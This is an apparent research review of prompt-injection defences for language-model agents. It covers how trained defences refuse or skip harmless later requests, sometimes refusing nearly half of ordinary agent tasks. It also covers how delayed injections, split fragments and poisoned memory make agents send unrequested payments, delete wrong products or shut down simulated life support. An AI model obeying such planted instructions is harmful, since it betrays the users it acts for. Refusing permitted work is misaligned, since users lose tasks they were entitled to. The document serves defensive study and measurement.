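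The effect also appeared on harder exams. On 100 graduate-level science questions from GPQA, Mistral with SecAlign left 74.0% of the second questions unanswered. On 30 competition problems from AIME 2024, the undefended Mistral always gave an answer, but none was correct. The StruQ version left 40.0% of the second problems unanswered and the SecAlign version 33.3%.

The comparison with the undefended models may be flawed. According to Li and colleagues, the undefended results come from questions asked one at a time, and the defended results from two questions asked at once. If so, the gap between 4.0% and 90.0% reflects both the defence and the longer prompt. Comparing the first and second questions within each defended model avoids this problem.

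### What counted as a refusal

Li and colleagues call the share of unanswered questions a refusal rate, but it includes every response from which they could not extract an answer in the expected format. These include explicit refusals, empty responses and responses that stop after the first answer. The defended models also wrote much shorter responses than the undefended ones, so in many of these "refusals" the model may have stopped early. Either way, the user gets no answer to the second question, but a missing answer doesn't show that the model mistook the question for an attack.

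The exam questions don't contain phrases typical of attacks, so such phrases can't explain the results. Li and colleagues tested the effect of these phrases by asking models whether 113 harmless prompts containing attack-related words were injections. Llama 3 wrongly flagged 7.1% of them without a defence, 12.4% with StruQ and 15.9% with SecAlign. For Mistral, the rates were 2.7%, 15.0% and 0%. The words had a smaller and less consistent effect than question order.

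### Which field held the second question

StruQ and SecAlign train a model to ignore an extra instruction in the data field, so a model that doesn't answer a question there could be doing close to what it was trained to do.

In the Llama prompts, the system message asked the model to answer two questions, the user message held the first question, and a third message with the role "input" held the second. The second question therefore differed from the first in both position and role. How much the role matters depends on the format used to train the defended models:

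- In Meta-SecAlign's format, the input role marks untrusted data, so the second question was where the model had learned to ignore instructions.
- In the original SecAlign format for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the system message holds the instruction and the user message holds the data. There is no input role, so the second question came after a marker that the model had not seen in training.

In the second case, a drop in performance would not be surprising. Chen and colleagues warn in the SecAlign paper that their models may perform unpredictably worse in any prompt format other than the one used in training.

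Even in Meta-SecAlign's format, skipping the second question is not fully correct, because the trusted system message asked for both answers and so made that question material for the task. In SecAlign's prime-number training example, too, the model is supposed to use a command in the data as material for its answer. A defended model can learn this. When Chen and colleagues asked Meta-SecAlign-70B to reword commands without carrying them out, it did so correctly in 78.9% of cases, compared with 19.8% for the undefended model.

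The Mistral prompts give a cleaner test because both questions were in the same block. SecAlign's format for Mistral separates instruction and data with only a space, so no role marker or other special token marked the second question as less trustworthy than the first. The jump from 1.1% to 89.6% unanswered is therefore good evidence that the model was relying on order.

### Five questions in one prompt

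Li and colleagues extended the test to 173 prompts with five MMLU questions each, on undefended Mistral and its StruQ version. The undefended model kept answering at every position. The StruQ version's response rate fell sharply from the second question onwards, and its accuracy fell with it. Both models received the same prompts, so prompt length alone can't explain the difference.

The early drop suggests that the model learned to do the first task and ignore the rest. If it had learned to ignore only the last instruction, it would have answered the first four questions and skipped the fifth. Li and colleagues suggest that once something early in the prompt triggers a rejection, the model becomes suspicious of everything after it. The model may also have simply learned to stop after one answer, since each StruQ training example had one correct response to one instruction.

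The difference between these rules matters for an agent. A model that ignores only the last instruction may follow a planted line in the landlord's notice once the email arrives after it. If the model instead does only the first task, it may ignore planted lines in both the notice and the email, because the user's request came before them.

### When all of the text is trusted

Li and colleagues did not test Meta-SecAlign, whose training injections vary in position. Shilov, Yang and colleagues did test it in *Heads of Security* (2026), but they marked the whole prompt as trusted, so the model had no untrusted field to react to.

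The tests used few-shot prompts, which give the model worked examples before the question it has to answer. GSM8K is a set of math word problems.

| Test | Worked examples | Undefended Llama-3.3-70B | Meta-SecAlign-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0 | 84.5% | 84.5% |
| MMLU | 5 | 82.8% | 28.4% |
| GSM8K | 0 | 93.0% | 92.2% |
| GSM8K | 1 | 93.7% | 2.0% |
| GSM8K | 8 | 95.7% | 68.0% |

Without examples in the prompt, the defence barely lowered Meta-SecAlign's MMLU score. With five examples, the score was close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Shilov and colleagues read the model's responses and found that it often answered one of the examples instead of the final question. Varying the position of the injections within the data therefore did not stop the model from favouring earlier tasks.

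Eight examples were no worse than one, which suggests that the problem isn't simply distance from the start of the prompt. A prompt with one example looks most like the training data, where every input had two tasks and the correct response was always to the first. A worked example also looks like one of the training attacks, in which a fake answer comes before a new instruction. The model may therefore be reacting more to a familiar structure than to position.

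A test with a different prompt layout supports this reading. When Shilov and colleagues put each worked example in its own pair of user and assistant messages, Meta-SecAlign's MMLU score rose from 28.4% to 81.7%. The Meta-SecAlign paper used this layout for its own few-shot tests, which helps explain why it reported almost no loss.

Separate messages did not completely solve the problem. In another test, Shilov and colleagues gave the models 100 conversations, each with three unrelated user requests. One request in each conversation came with harmless data in the untrusted field. The undefended model completed 97–100% of the requests at every turn. Meta-SecAlign completed 43% of the second requests when the data came with them. When the data came with the first request, Meta-SecAlign completed 71% of the second requests and 82% of the third, although those later turns contained only trusted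 text.

In one conversation, the user first asked about Thai food. The second request came with data that named chocolate chip cookies, but the model wrote a recipe for pad thai. When the user then asked why it is a bad idea to give a mouse a cookie, the model went back to the recipe. An agent that behaves this way could keep working on an old request after the user has moved on, even without an attacker.

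Shilov and colleagues trained their own defence on the same kind of data without causing these failures. It adjusts how strongly each attention head, a component that draws information from other tokens, reads trusted and untrusted text. The adjustments depend on each token's trust label and not on its position, so they can't directly encode a rule such as "ignore the last instruction". The model with this defence scored 82.4% on MMLU with five examples, partly because the adjustments change very little when almost all of the text has the same label. However, the defence lowered utility from 33.7% to 18.3% on AgentDyn, a benchmark with shopping, GitHub and everyday tasks.

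### Failures before the first tool output

An agent's prompt often contains harmless text near the end, because the user's request comes after a long system prompt. In *The Autonomy Tax*, Li and Zhao (2026) ran defended models on AgentDojo's 97 user tasks and examined the first step, before any tool output arrived.

| Model | Valid first action | Explicit refusal | Malformed output |
|---|---|---|---|
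| Llama 3 8B, undefended | 96.9% | 1.0% | 2.1% |
| Llama 3 8B, StruQ | 22.7% | 8.2% | 69.1% |
| Llama 3 8B, SecAlign | 52.6% | 47.4% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Meta-SecAlign | 94.8% | 0.0% | 5.2% |

The two defended Mistral models had almost the same results as their Llama 3 counterparts. A positional shortcut could explain why the SecAlign models declined to act on the user's request. It explains the StruQ models' malformed tool calls less well, because these suggest that the models tried to act but could no longer follow the required format. An unfamiliar prompt format or general damage from fine-tuning could cause such errors even if the models were not sensitive to position.

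Meta-SecAlign's much better result doesn't establish the cause either. Meta-SecAlign varied the position of the training injections, but it also took its training answers from the model itself and started from a newer version of Llama.

### Why a positional shortcut flatters end-only tests

Suppose an undefended model follows 70% of injections at the end of the newest tool output and 40% of injections in older outputs. Training then teaches it to skip the last instruction 90% of the time, whoever wrote it, and changes nothing else. Attack success falls from 70% to 7% at the end but stays at 40% in older outputs. A test that puts every injection at the end would show only the tenfold improvement.

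The StruQ and SecAlign papers tested injections at the end of the prompt because that is the hardest position for an undefended model, but it is the easiest for a model with this shortcut.

To check whether a defended model ignores late text in general, experimenters could place a harmless user request at the same position as the injection. A defence that recognises authorship should make the model follow the user's late request and ignore the attacker's. A model that ignores both has a low attack success rate, but that is little evidence that it can tell the two apart. Mistral with SecAlign answered only about 10% of harmless second questions, so its resistance to late injections may come partly from ignoring any late text.

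These probes can show that a defended model relies on order, but not that an attacker would succeed by moving an injection earlier. None of the harmless prompts contained an injection, and a model that ignores late text doesn't necessarily follow hostile text placed before it. For example, the end-only version of Meta-SecAlign ignored many legitimate requests but still resisted fixed-wording injections at the start of the data.

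A model's habit of favouring earlier instructions is more likely to help an attacker once the user makes a second request, so a direct test would need to put a hostile tool output between two user requests.

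## Tests of injections that act after they have become history

Szczepaniak and colleagues used delayed injections to test what happens when a hostile tool output comes between two user messages. These are instructions for the agent to act once a condition is met, such as the user sending a certain kind of message. In the rent example, the landlord's notice might contain an instruction to transfer money when the user signs off. The agent reads the notice, adjusts the rent correctly and reports back. When the user says thanks, the agent makes the transfer, which the user never requested. By then the notice is an old tool output, and the newest text in the context is the user's harmless message.

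### The same goal with immediate or delayed wording

Szczepaniak and colleagues ran 896 of their matched pairs in AgentDojo's environments. Each pair had an immediate and a delayed version of the same attack. Every run had two turns. In the first, the agent did a harmless task that required it to read the document. In the second, the user sent the triggering message, regardless of which version the agent had read. An attack succeeded if the agent made the tool call the attacker wanted and the call took effect in the test environment.

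| Model | Immediate, either turn | Delayed, turn 1 | Delayed, turn 2 | Delayed, either turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.20 | 0.0% | 0.3% | 33.9% | 34.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.1% | 0.0% | 26.1% | 26.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.0% | 2.6% | 17.1% | 19.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.4% | 10.3% | 12.8% | 18.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.0% | 0.2% | 12.8% | 13.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.0% | 0.1% | 2.0% | 2.1% |
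| Mean | 2.4% | | | 16.5% |

The delayed version succeeded more often on every model. Having a second turn doesn't explain this, because the immediate version also had one and never succeeded in that turn on any model.

The success rate depended heavily on the kind of trigger. On Grok-4.20, 59.6% of delayed injections succeeded when the trigger was a closing phrase such as "thanks", compared with 19.3% when it was a word for a task. Closing phrases are also common, so an attacker can expect many users to send one.

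The researchers also tested nine commercial agents, including Codex, Claude Code and Gemini CLI, with 30 attacks of each type per agent. Delayed injections succeeded in 43–83% of trials, depending on the agent, and immediate ones in at most 3%. Thirty trials give only rough estimates, so a measured 43% is compatible with a true rate of 27% to 61%. The researchers also note that a stronger immediate attack might narrow the gap.

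Newer models vary widely in how often they follow delayed injections. *Can agents whose sole duty is to keep humans alive be hijacked* (2026) used such injections to try to make agents shut down a simulated crew's life support. GPT-6 almost never started the shutdown. Grok 4.7 started it in every trial where the injection had a trusted framing, and less often when the injection came through less trusted channels.

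### Meta-SecAlign at the later turn

The most relevant result for transfer comes from Meta-SecAlign-70B, which was trained with every injection in the last message before the answer. Szczepaniak and colleagues tested it and the undefended Llama-3.3-70B on 2,002 pairs of two-turn episodes.

| Model | Immediate, either turn | Delayed, turn 1 | Delayed, turn 2 | Delayed, either turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
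| Undefended | 18.7% | 12.0% | 17.1% | 27.5% |
| Meta-SecAlign-70B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 11.8% | 11.8% |

Meta-SecAlign followed no injections at turn 1, when it read them, whether they were immediate or delayed. At turn 2, it followed 11.8% of the delayed injections (237 of 2,002), so a test that ended after turn 1 would have shown no successful attacks. Defensive training removed all of the successes at turn 1 but less than a third of those at turn 2.

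The true rate at turn 2 may be somewhat higher, because some requests in these experiments exceeded the context limit and came back empty, and empty responses count as failed attacks. The researchers did not track this problem in the Meta-SecAlign runs, but they estimate that it lowered the measured rate by 2 to 3 percentage points.

The 0% for delayed injections at turn 1 is also weaker evidence of resistance than it looks, because even a model that fully accepted a delayed instruction would do nothing until its condition was met. The undefended model acted too early in 12.0% of runs. Training may have stopped the model from acting early without making it disregard the instruction.

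The researchers say the later failures happen because, by turn 2, the malicious text has moved from the untrusted data channel into trusted conversation history. But if the software resends the old tool output with its original role marker, as agent software normally does, the text is still marked as untrusted. The change is that a trusted user message now comes after it, an order that never occurred in Meta-SecAlign's training.

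### Further training on two-turn examples

If the failure comes from a gap in the training data, adding the missing examples should help. The researchers continued training Meta-SecAlign on 1,200 pairs of answers to conversations with the same two-turn structure. In each conversation, a tool output contained a delayed injection and the user then sent the trigger. The preferred answer did not follow the planted instruction.

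| Training steps | Delayed injections that succeeded |
|---|---|
| 0 | 11.84% |
| 50 | 9.59% |
| 100 | 9.69% |
| 150 | 10.44% |

The best version followed 192 of the 2,002 delayed injections (9.59%), compared with 237 before training. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference, but the number of successful attacks fell by only about a fifth. More training didn't help, and the rate had risen again by the end. The researchers chose the best version using the same episodes they used to measure its rate, so 9.59% may be slightly too low.

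They left "thanks", "bye", "ok" and "sure" out of the training data to test whether the model would resist triggers it hadn't seen. However, they report only overall rates, so the model may have learned to resist the triggers in its training data and still obeyed these four. Closing phrases were the most effective triggers on most models, so failures on those alone could account for much of the remaining 9.59%.

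The experiment used one training method and a single pass through 1,200 examples. This small amount of two-turn training did not solve the problem, but a larger or more varied set of examples might do better.

### What changes along with age

The Meta-SecAlign result doesn't isolate the effect of position. Between the two turns, the injection gets older, its condition is met, and the trigger arrives in a message from the user, whom the model is supposed to obey. When the trigger is a closing phrase, the user also has no task left for the agent, so no other task competes with the planted instruction.

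The immediate injections partly control for age. They were just as old at turn 2, yet the seven undefended models never followed them at that turn, so age alone doesn't make a model obey an instruction it has already ignored. But an instruction to act at once gives the model little reason to act a turn later. Because the undefended rate is already zero, the test also can't show whether defensive training protects against old text.

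A better control would use the same conditional injection in every run and change only when and how its condition is met. The injection's wording would have to cover both past and future messages. The user's last message would always contain an ordinary task, so the agent would have something else to do.

| Version | Where the trigger appears | Clean tool outputs between injection and trigger |
|---|---|---|
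| Already met | In the user's request, before the injection | Not applicable |
| Met at the next turn | In the user's next message | 0 |
| Met after a delay | In a later user message | 5 |
| Met by a tool | In the next tool output | 0 |

In the "already met" version, the injection is the newest text when the agent can first act on it, so a defence that covers only recent text should apply. If Meta-SecAlign resisted that version but failed the two in which the user sends the trigger later, its resistance would depend on the injection being recent. If it also failed the "already met" version, conditional wording would be enough to defeat it, even in a new tool output. The tool version would show whether the trigger has to come from a trusted source.

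Experimenters would also need to run all four versions on the undefended model. A delayed attack may be more effective even before any defensive training, so they should compare how much the training reduces the success rate in each version.

### Longer delays and false facts

*Plant, Persist, Trigger* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested much longer delays. It compared attacks that act during the user's current request with attacks that act during a later one. For the later attacks, the planted text stayed in the conversation history, a separate memory, or a saved "skill" (a procedure the agent reuses). The table shows average success across seven models.

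| What the attacker plants | Same request | Later, from history | Later, from memory | Later, from a skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An instruction | 8.8% | 27.0% | 32.4% | 39.2% |
| An instruction that needs more information from the user | 0.5% | 25.7% | 31.5% | 39.0% |
| A false fact | 14.1% | 68.9% | 40.7% | 58.8% |

The "history" column is the most relevant to old tool outputs. On average, all three attacks succeeded more often there than in the original request, but results varied by model. DeepSeek-R1 followed 17.9% of planted instructions in the same request and 74.1% in a later one. For GPT-5.4, the rates were 3.7% and 0.0%. The researchers used a different template for each setting, which weakens this comparison as it does the one between immediate and delayed injections.

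False facts succeeded even against models that ignored old instructions. GPT-5.4 acted on 51.3% of the false facts in its history. In one test with another model, the user asked the agent to delete a discontinued product from an online shop. The agent used a product number that an attacker had planted earlier, so it deleted the wrong product. Training a model to ignore commands in tool outputs may not prevent this, because the planted text contains no command.

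To measure the effect of delay, Li and colleagues added harmless user requests between the planted false fact and the request that used it. This comes much closer to changing only the fact's age. When the fact was in the conversation history, attack success fell from 62.7% to 40.7% as the test grew to 20 interactions. The drop suggests that old text gradually loses influence but can still cause harm many requests later. Old instructions may lose influence at a different rate, since the experiment used only false facts.

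### Attacks spread over several tool outputs

In *Divide and Inject*, Lee, Wei and colleagues (2026) split each malicious instruction into two incomplete fragments and added a request for the agent to combine them. An automated search then improved the wording by running the target agent up to 129 times per attack. The success rates therefore apply to an attacker who can test attacks on the same agent beforehand.

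In the main experiment, one piece of retrieved content contained both the fragments and about 8,000 tokens of filler. The attack succeeded in 61.4% of cases, averaged over seven models, compared with 32.8% for a similar search that kept the instruction whole and used no filler. On four models, fragments without filler never succeeded, so long contexts seem to matter. However, the researchers chose those four models because the full attack had helped most on them.

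Another experiment put the fragments in separate tool outputs.

| Model | 8,000 tokens of filler | 16,000 tokens of filler |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 85.2% | 96.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 70.4% | 59.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 55.6% | 77.8% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 37.0% | 44.4% |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 33.3% | 51.9% |
| Qwen-3.6-27B | 3.7% | 3.7% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Mean | 40.7% | 47.6% |

These results confirm that agents can assemble an instruction from several outputs. They don't isolate the effect of splitting the instruction, because this version also repeated each fragment three times and added an opening passage encouraging the agent to remember related information.

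The attack also still relies on the newest tool output, which contains the request to combine the fragments, so a model that rejected every request in the newest output would probably resist it. A harder test for such a model would put all the hostile text in older outputs, or use fragments that need no final request, like the "refunds account" split between the landlord's notice and the email.

*AgentLAB* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests attacks that build up over several turns. Some of its 644 cases have a malicious user, and others have hostile text in the agent's environment. In its "task injection" attack, the attacker divides a malicious task into several tool calls and links them to the user's task with harmless-looking steps. Each new tool output makes the next step seem reasonable. The paper compares this attack with a single fixed injection.

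| Model | Single injection | Injections over several turns |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 | 81.9% | 93.1% |
| Llama-3.1 | 50.7% | 86.8% |
| GPT-4o | 62.5% | 79.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 41.0% | 43.1% |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.1% | 21.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The multi-turn attacker could also rewrite each message after seeing the agent's response, an advantage that most people who plant text in an email or a web page don't have. But the number of turns seems to matter too. Success against GPT-4o rose from zero to about 80% as the turn limit increased to five, while extra rounds of rewriting had a smaller effect.

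Even so, the comparison provides little evidence about old injections. The attacker can put new hostile text in the newest output each turn, so the agent might follow a series of fresh injections without ever acting on an old one. A model that resisted every injection in the newest output but none in older text would stop such a series at its first step.

### Injections in memory and summaries

Injected text can outlast the conversation if the agent saves it. *MemHarmBench* (2026) gives the example of an imported note that tells an agent to name a different company as the recipient in future expense summaries. The agent saves this as a default rule. In a later session, the user asks for an ordinary summary and gets one that names the wrong company as the recipient. The agent has completed the task, so the user may not notice the change.

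*MemoryDojo* (2026) describes the process formally. The memory after session *t* is

*M*<sub>t</sub> = *U*(*M*<sub>t−1</sub>, τ<sub>t</sub>)

where τ<sub>t</sub> is the record of the session and *U* is whatever process updates the memory. The attacker adds hostile text to one tool output in one session and leaves all later tool results alone. Any effect in a later session must therefore come from what the system saved or from changes the agent had already made.

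An agent could also read the old text directly if its earlier conversation were still available. *Injection-Execution Dissociation* (2026) rules this out by discarding the original conversation before the later session, so a successful attack shows that the instruction survived in memory.

Saving text to memory also removes information the model needs to judge it. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) points out that agents retrieve saved entries without checking their source. A model that relies on a role marker to identify untrusted text may then read the attacker's words without that marker. The paper reports an average attack success rate of 50.46% on two agents, with higher rates when an agent reads and writes memory more freely. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) found that text in outside documents could make ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini save false memories about the user.

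Injections can persist in a similar way within one long task, through summaries of old context. When the context gets too long, many agents replace the older part with a summary, a step known as compaction. In the setup that *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) describes, the summary becomes the agent's only record of that history and the starting point for the next summary. A planted instruction copied into the first summary can therefore pass into later ones.

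*Context Compaction Theory* (2026) adds that the model writes the summary before it knows what the user will ask next, and that each further summary can only lose information. The two compaction papers don't test injections, so they don't show whether a planted rule would survive summarization. The model might drop the rule because it seems irrelevant, or keep it in case it matters later.

### Whether removing the text helps

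Szczepaniak and colleagues tested detectors that check each tool output before the model reads it. Without a defence, the attack success rate was 34.3%. A version of Prompt Guard 2 retrained on delayed injections lowered it to 7.5%. Their own small detector lowered it to 3.0% with a threshold meant to flag 5% of harmless outputs, but only to 25.8% with a threshold meant to flag fewer. They calculated these rates from logs of undefended runs, so they didn't measure how many user tasks the agent would still complete with a detector in place. They also didn't test attackers who reword the condition to avoid detection, and they leave to future work whether dropping or summarising old tool outputs would stop delayed injections.

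Jiang and colleagues tested a detector on tool outputs as well, and compared it with repeating the user's request in every round. Averaging their results over the six models gives these attack success rates:

| Attack | No defence | Repeated request | Detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task injection | 54.1% | 47.1% | 11.9% |
| Gradual change of the agent's objective | 55.6% | 33.3% | 14.6% |
| Memory poisoning | 50.6% | 32.0% | 38.3% |

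The detector stopped most of the attacks delivered through a series of tool outputs, but only about a quarter of those delivered through memory. Poisoned memories may be harder to detect because the attacker writes them to look like ordinary notes about the user's preferences.

Starting a new session removes the old conversation but not the agent's memory. Li and colleagues took cases in which an agent had saved the hostile text but not yet carried out the attack, and sent another trigger in a new session without planting anything new. For instructions planted in Qwen3.5-Plus's memory, the share of successful writes that led to a successful attack rose from 41.0% to 85.6%. A monitor that checked tool outputs and blocked unsafe writes to memory or skills reduced attack success across four models from 31.8% to 16.4%.

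A direct test of deletion would be easy to add to the Meta-SecAlign experiment. After turn 1, the software would remove the tool output but keep the agent's reply. The user would then send the same trigger. Any attack that still succeeded would have to work through something the agent wrote or did at turn 1. The user's second message would also need to include some requests that depend on the deleted document, to measure how much utility the agent loses without it.

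## Adversarial training when the input arrives step by step

StruQ, SecAlign and Meta-SecAlign train a model on attacks that the developer wrote in advance. In adversarial training, the developer keeps searching for attacks that beat the current model and trains the model on those. For a single input, the usual objective is

min<sub>θ</sub> E<sub>(x, y)</sub> [ max<sub>a ∈ A(x)</sub> *L*(θ; *x* + *a*, *y*) ]

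Here *x* is a clean input, *y* is the right response, and *A*(*x*) is the set of hostile texts the attacker could add. The loss *L* is high when the model with parameters θ responds badly. The inner maximum is the loss from the attacker's best choice of text, and the outer minimum is over θ, so training lowers the average of this worst-case loss. Nobody can check every possible text, so the developer uses the strongest attack that a search finds within a fixed budget.

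### Why fixed attacks fall short

Static training uses a few attack templates instead of searching for strong attacks, so the model may learn to resist those templates and still follow stronger wording. In *May I Have Your Attention?* (2025), Pandya and colleagues designed attacks around the internal workings of StruQ and SecAlign models and reached success rates of up to 70%.

*SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compared fixed and adaptive attacks on Qwen3.6-27B with and without Meta-SecAlign training. The adaptive attack was a genetic search, in which a language model repeatedly rewrote the most promising injections after seeing how the target responded.

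| Test | Cases | Undefended | Meta-SecAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEP, fixed templates | 9,160 | 98.9% | 2.9% |
| SEP, genetic search | 1,024 | 100.0% | 93.7% |
| AgentDojo, fixed template | 949 | 26.9% | 2.2% |
| AgentDojo, genetic search | 80 | 81.3% | 78.8% |

The search could make up to 800 attempts per case and needed only one to work, so even a very resistant model may fail the test. If each attempt had an independent 0.3% chance of working, at least one would work in 91% of cases. The success rates of fixed and adaptive attacks are therefore not directly comparable, but the defended and undefended models can be compared because they faced the same search. On AgentDojo, the search succeeded in 65 of 80 cases against the undefended model and 63 against the defended one. The defence increased the average length of a successful search from 26 attempts to 109.

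The most effective wording also differs between models. Mou and colleagues tested six templates for presenting malicious instructions. The "tool selection" template worked best on GPT-5, with a success rate of 59.14%, but its rate on Gemini 3.1 Pro was 32.56%. Another template worked best on Gemini, at 63.20%. A developer who uses one template for all models will probably miss the worst case for some of them.

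### The objective for one tool output

For an agent, the simplest version of the objective keeps the history clean and lets the attacker change only the newest tool output. Before action *j*, the context consists of the previous context *c*<sub>j−1</sub>, the previous action *a*<sub>j−1</sub> and the newest output *o*<sub>j−1</sub>. The attacker replaces that output with a hostile version õ:

min<sub>θ</sub> E [ max<sub>õ ∈ A(o<sub>j−1</sub>)</sub> *L*(θ; *c*<sub>j−1</sub>, *a*<sub>j−1</sub>, õ, *y*) ]

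This is the standard objective, where *y* is the correct next action. It trains the model against injections that appear only in the newest part of the context, and it needs only one response per attack.

*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) describes the attacker's side in a similar way. The agent's input is divided into a part the attacker can't change and the attacker's own text, and the attacker searches for text that makes a target response as likely as possible. The paper compares GCG with TAP, in which one language model writes injections, a second scores the results, and the search continues from the best candidates. On 80 AgentDojo task pairs, TAP succeeded against Qwen3-4B in 45.2% of cases and GCG in 24.1%. Against GPT-5, TAP succeeded in only about 5% of cases.

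Both searches favour attacks that work immediately. GCG looks for text that makes the agent immediately agree to carry out the attacker's goal, and TAP scores the agent's first response. Delayed injections would usually score low and drop out of the search, so a developer who chose training attacks by these scores would find few of them, even if the search placed text in old tool outputs.

### The objective for a whole run

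Over a whole run, the agent and the attacker take turns. The agent takes action *a*<sub>j</sub>, the environment returns *o*<sub>j</sub>, and the attacker may change it to õ<sub>j</sub> before the agent reads it. The attacker's choice can depend on everything that has happened so far. If ν is the attacker's strategy, τ the record of the run and *C*(τ) its final cost, the objective becomes

min<sub>θ</sub> max<sub>ν</sub> E<sub>τ</sub> [ *C*(τ) ]

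The loss might be 1 if the attacker reaches their goal, plus a smaller penalty if the agent fails the user's task. Without that penalty, the agent could reach zero loss by never calling a tool.

To find the attacker's best strategy against a fixed agent, we can work backwards from the end. Let *V*<sub>j</sub> be the expected final cost just before action *j*, assuming the attacker makes the best choices from then on. Then

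*V*<sub>j</sub> = E<sub>a<sub>j</sub>, o<sub>j</sub></sub> [ max<sub>õ<sub>j</sub></sub> *V*<sub>j+1</sub> ]

and at the end of the run *V* equals *C*(τ). The attacker judges each hostile output by the final result it can lead to, while the one-output objective judges it by the very next action.

Suppose an attacker can add either of two lines to the landlord's notice. The first makes the agent send money immediately in 10% of runs and has no later effect. The second never changes the next action, but makes the agent pay the wrong account at step 3 in 30% of runs. A search that scores attacks only by their effect on the next action will select the first line for training and miss the second, which a search over the whole run would select.

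Researchers in reinforcement learning have studied a related problem, in which an attacker slightly changes what an agent observes but not the world itself. Zhang and colleagues showed in 2020 that finding the best attack on a fixed policy is itself a reinforcement learning problem, in which the attacker gains whatever the agent loses. In 2021, they used this to train agents by alternating between improving the attacker and improving the agent. Their attacker makes small changes to numbers, whereas a prompt injection can be any text.

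The whole-run objective may give the attacker too much power. Someone who plants a line in the notice usually can't see the agent's mailbox search and write an email to match it. A website's operator can do something close to this, because the agent's requests reach their server and they can change the next page. A more limited version of the objective requires the attacker to write all the hostile texts before the run begins. That attacker doesn't necessarily need to know what the user will ask. When Hofer and colleagues optimised one injection over many user tasks, it worked at least as well as injections written for a single task.

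### Training data, credit and coverage

An ordinary instruction dataset is enough for the one-output objective, but whole-run training needs agent runs. The option that takes the least work is to record clean runs and add hostile text to their tool outputs afterwards. However, the rest of the recording doesn't change in response to the injection. If the attacked agent would have opened a different email, the recording still shows the original one. A live environment solves this by returning the result of each action the agent takes, but the developer has to run the agent again for every attack.

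Live runs also make it harder to decide which action to correct. A Meta-SecAlign example has only one response, so the training signal applies to it directly. If a fifteen-step run ends with a payment to the wrong account, the mistake may be the payment itself or a plan at step 4 that included the attacker's account number. A score based only on the final state of the environment, like the one Mou and colleagues use, doesn't identify which action caused the failure.

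The attacker has the same difficulty. PISmith trains an attacker model by reinforcement learning on feedback from its target. Dhouib and colleagues tried PISmith on their models, but in most combinations of model and defence no injection earned a reward, so the attacker had nothing to learn from. They rightly don't count this as evidence of robustness. Rewards may be even rarer for an attacker whose injection has to persist through several steps before it takes effect.

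Training an attacker alongside the agent is also expensive, and the published gains are uneven. Chen and colleagues point out that ARLAS, one such method, had a reported security gain of only about 1% against fixed attacks on AgentDojo. They consider such training almost infeasible outside large AI companies.

In a run with fifteen actions, fourteen tool outputs can influence a later action. Pairing each output with each later action gives 14 + 13 + … + 1 = 105 combinations. Recent-only training covers only the 14 (13%) in which the injection has age 0. The other 91 may not all need separate training, but if the model has learned a positional shortcut, it is likely to fail on them.

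The agent's behaviour also limits what training covers. It chooses which files and emails to open, so an injection in a source it rarely reads will rarely contribute to training. And as the agent improves, it makes fewer of the mistakes it needs to learn to recover from. If it copies a planted line into its plan in 1% of runs, 10,000 runs provide only about 100 examples.

### The cost of attacking earlier text

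Searching for attacks takes much less computation when they are at the end of the context. Under causal attention, changing late text doesn't affect the model's internal states for earlier text, so the developer can store those states and reuse them for every candidate attack. For example, if the search tries 1,000 attacks of the same length at the end of a 10,000-token context, the model processes the earlier text once instead of 1,000 times.

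| What each candidate changes | Tokens processed once | Tokens processed per candidate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The last 500 tokens | 9,500 | 500 | 509,500 |
| Text starting after token 1,000 | 1,000 | 9,000 | 9,001,000 |

The totals are about 0.51 million and 9 million tokens, so the early attack takes almost 18 times as much processing. Most of the 9,000 tokens in the second row may be the same for every candidate, but the model has to recompute their internal states because those states depend on the hostile text before them.

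These totals cover only reading, and leave out the target's responses, the attacker model that writes the candidates and the judge that scores them. All the candidates in one search can share the stored states, but those states become invalid whenever training changes the model's parameters. The second row also assumes that the rest of the run stays the same. In a live environment, the developer would have to generate every later action again.

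In SecPO, Chen and colleagues tried 240 candidates for each of 19,157 training examples, or about 4.6 million responses. Adversarial training of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model took 18 hours on 16 Nvidia H200 chips. If each candidate had needed a fifteen-action run instead of one response, the search would have required about 69 million actions.

A developer could save money by searching for strong attack wording in the newest output and then reusing it in older outputs. This might work, because attacks that SecPO found against the Llama model also made useful training data for a much larger Qwen model. But that result only covers reuse across models, so reuse at other positions would need a separate test.

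### How SecPO changes the loss

Chen and colleagues trace part of Meta-SecAlign's weakness to direct preference optimisation (DPO), the loss it shares with SecAlign. DPO discourages the model from behaving too differently from the undefended model on the same input. When that input contains an injection, the undefended model often follows it, so the loss partly preserves the behaviour that training is meant to remove.

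They replace this reference with an imaginary ideal model that meets much the same standard as the one Dhouib and colleagues set: it responds to an injected input as the undefended model would to the clean version. The developer already has the undefended model and the clean input, so nobody needs to build the ideal model. The new loss is

*L* = −log σ( β log [π<sub>θ</sub>(*y*<sub>w</sub> | *x*<sub>inj</sub>) / π<sub>undef</sub>(*y*<sub>w</sub> | *x*<sub>clean</sub>)] − β log [π<sub>θ</sub>(*y*<sub>l</sub> | *x*<sub>inj</sub>) / π<sub>undef</sub>(*y*<sub>l</sub> | *x*<sub>clean</sub>)] )

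As in SecAlign, *y*<sub>w</sub> answers the user and *y*<sub>l</sub> answers the attacker. The only change is that the undefended model in the denominators takes *x*<sub>clean</sub> as input instead of *x*<sub>inj</sub>.

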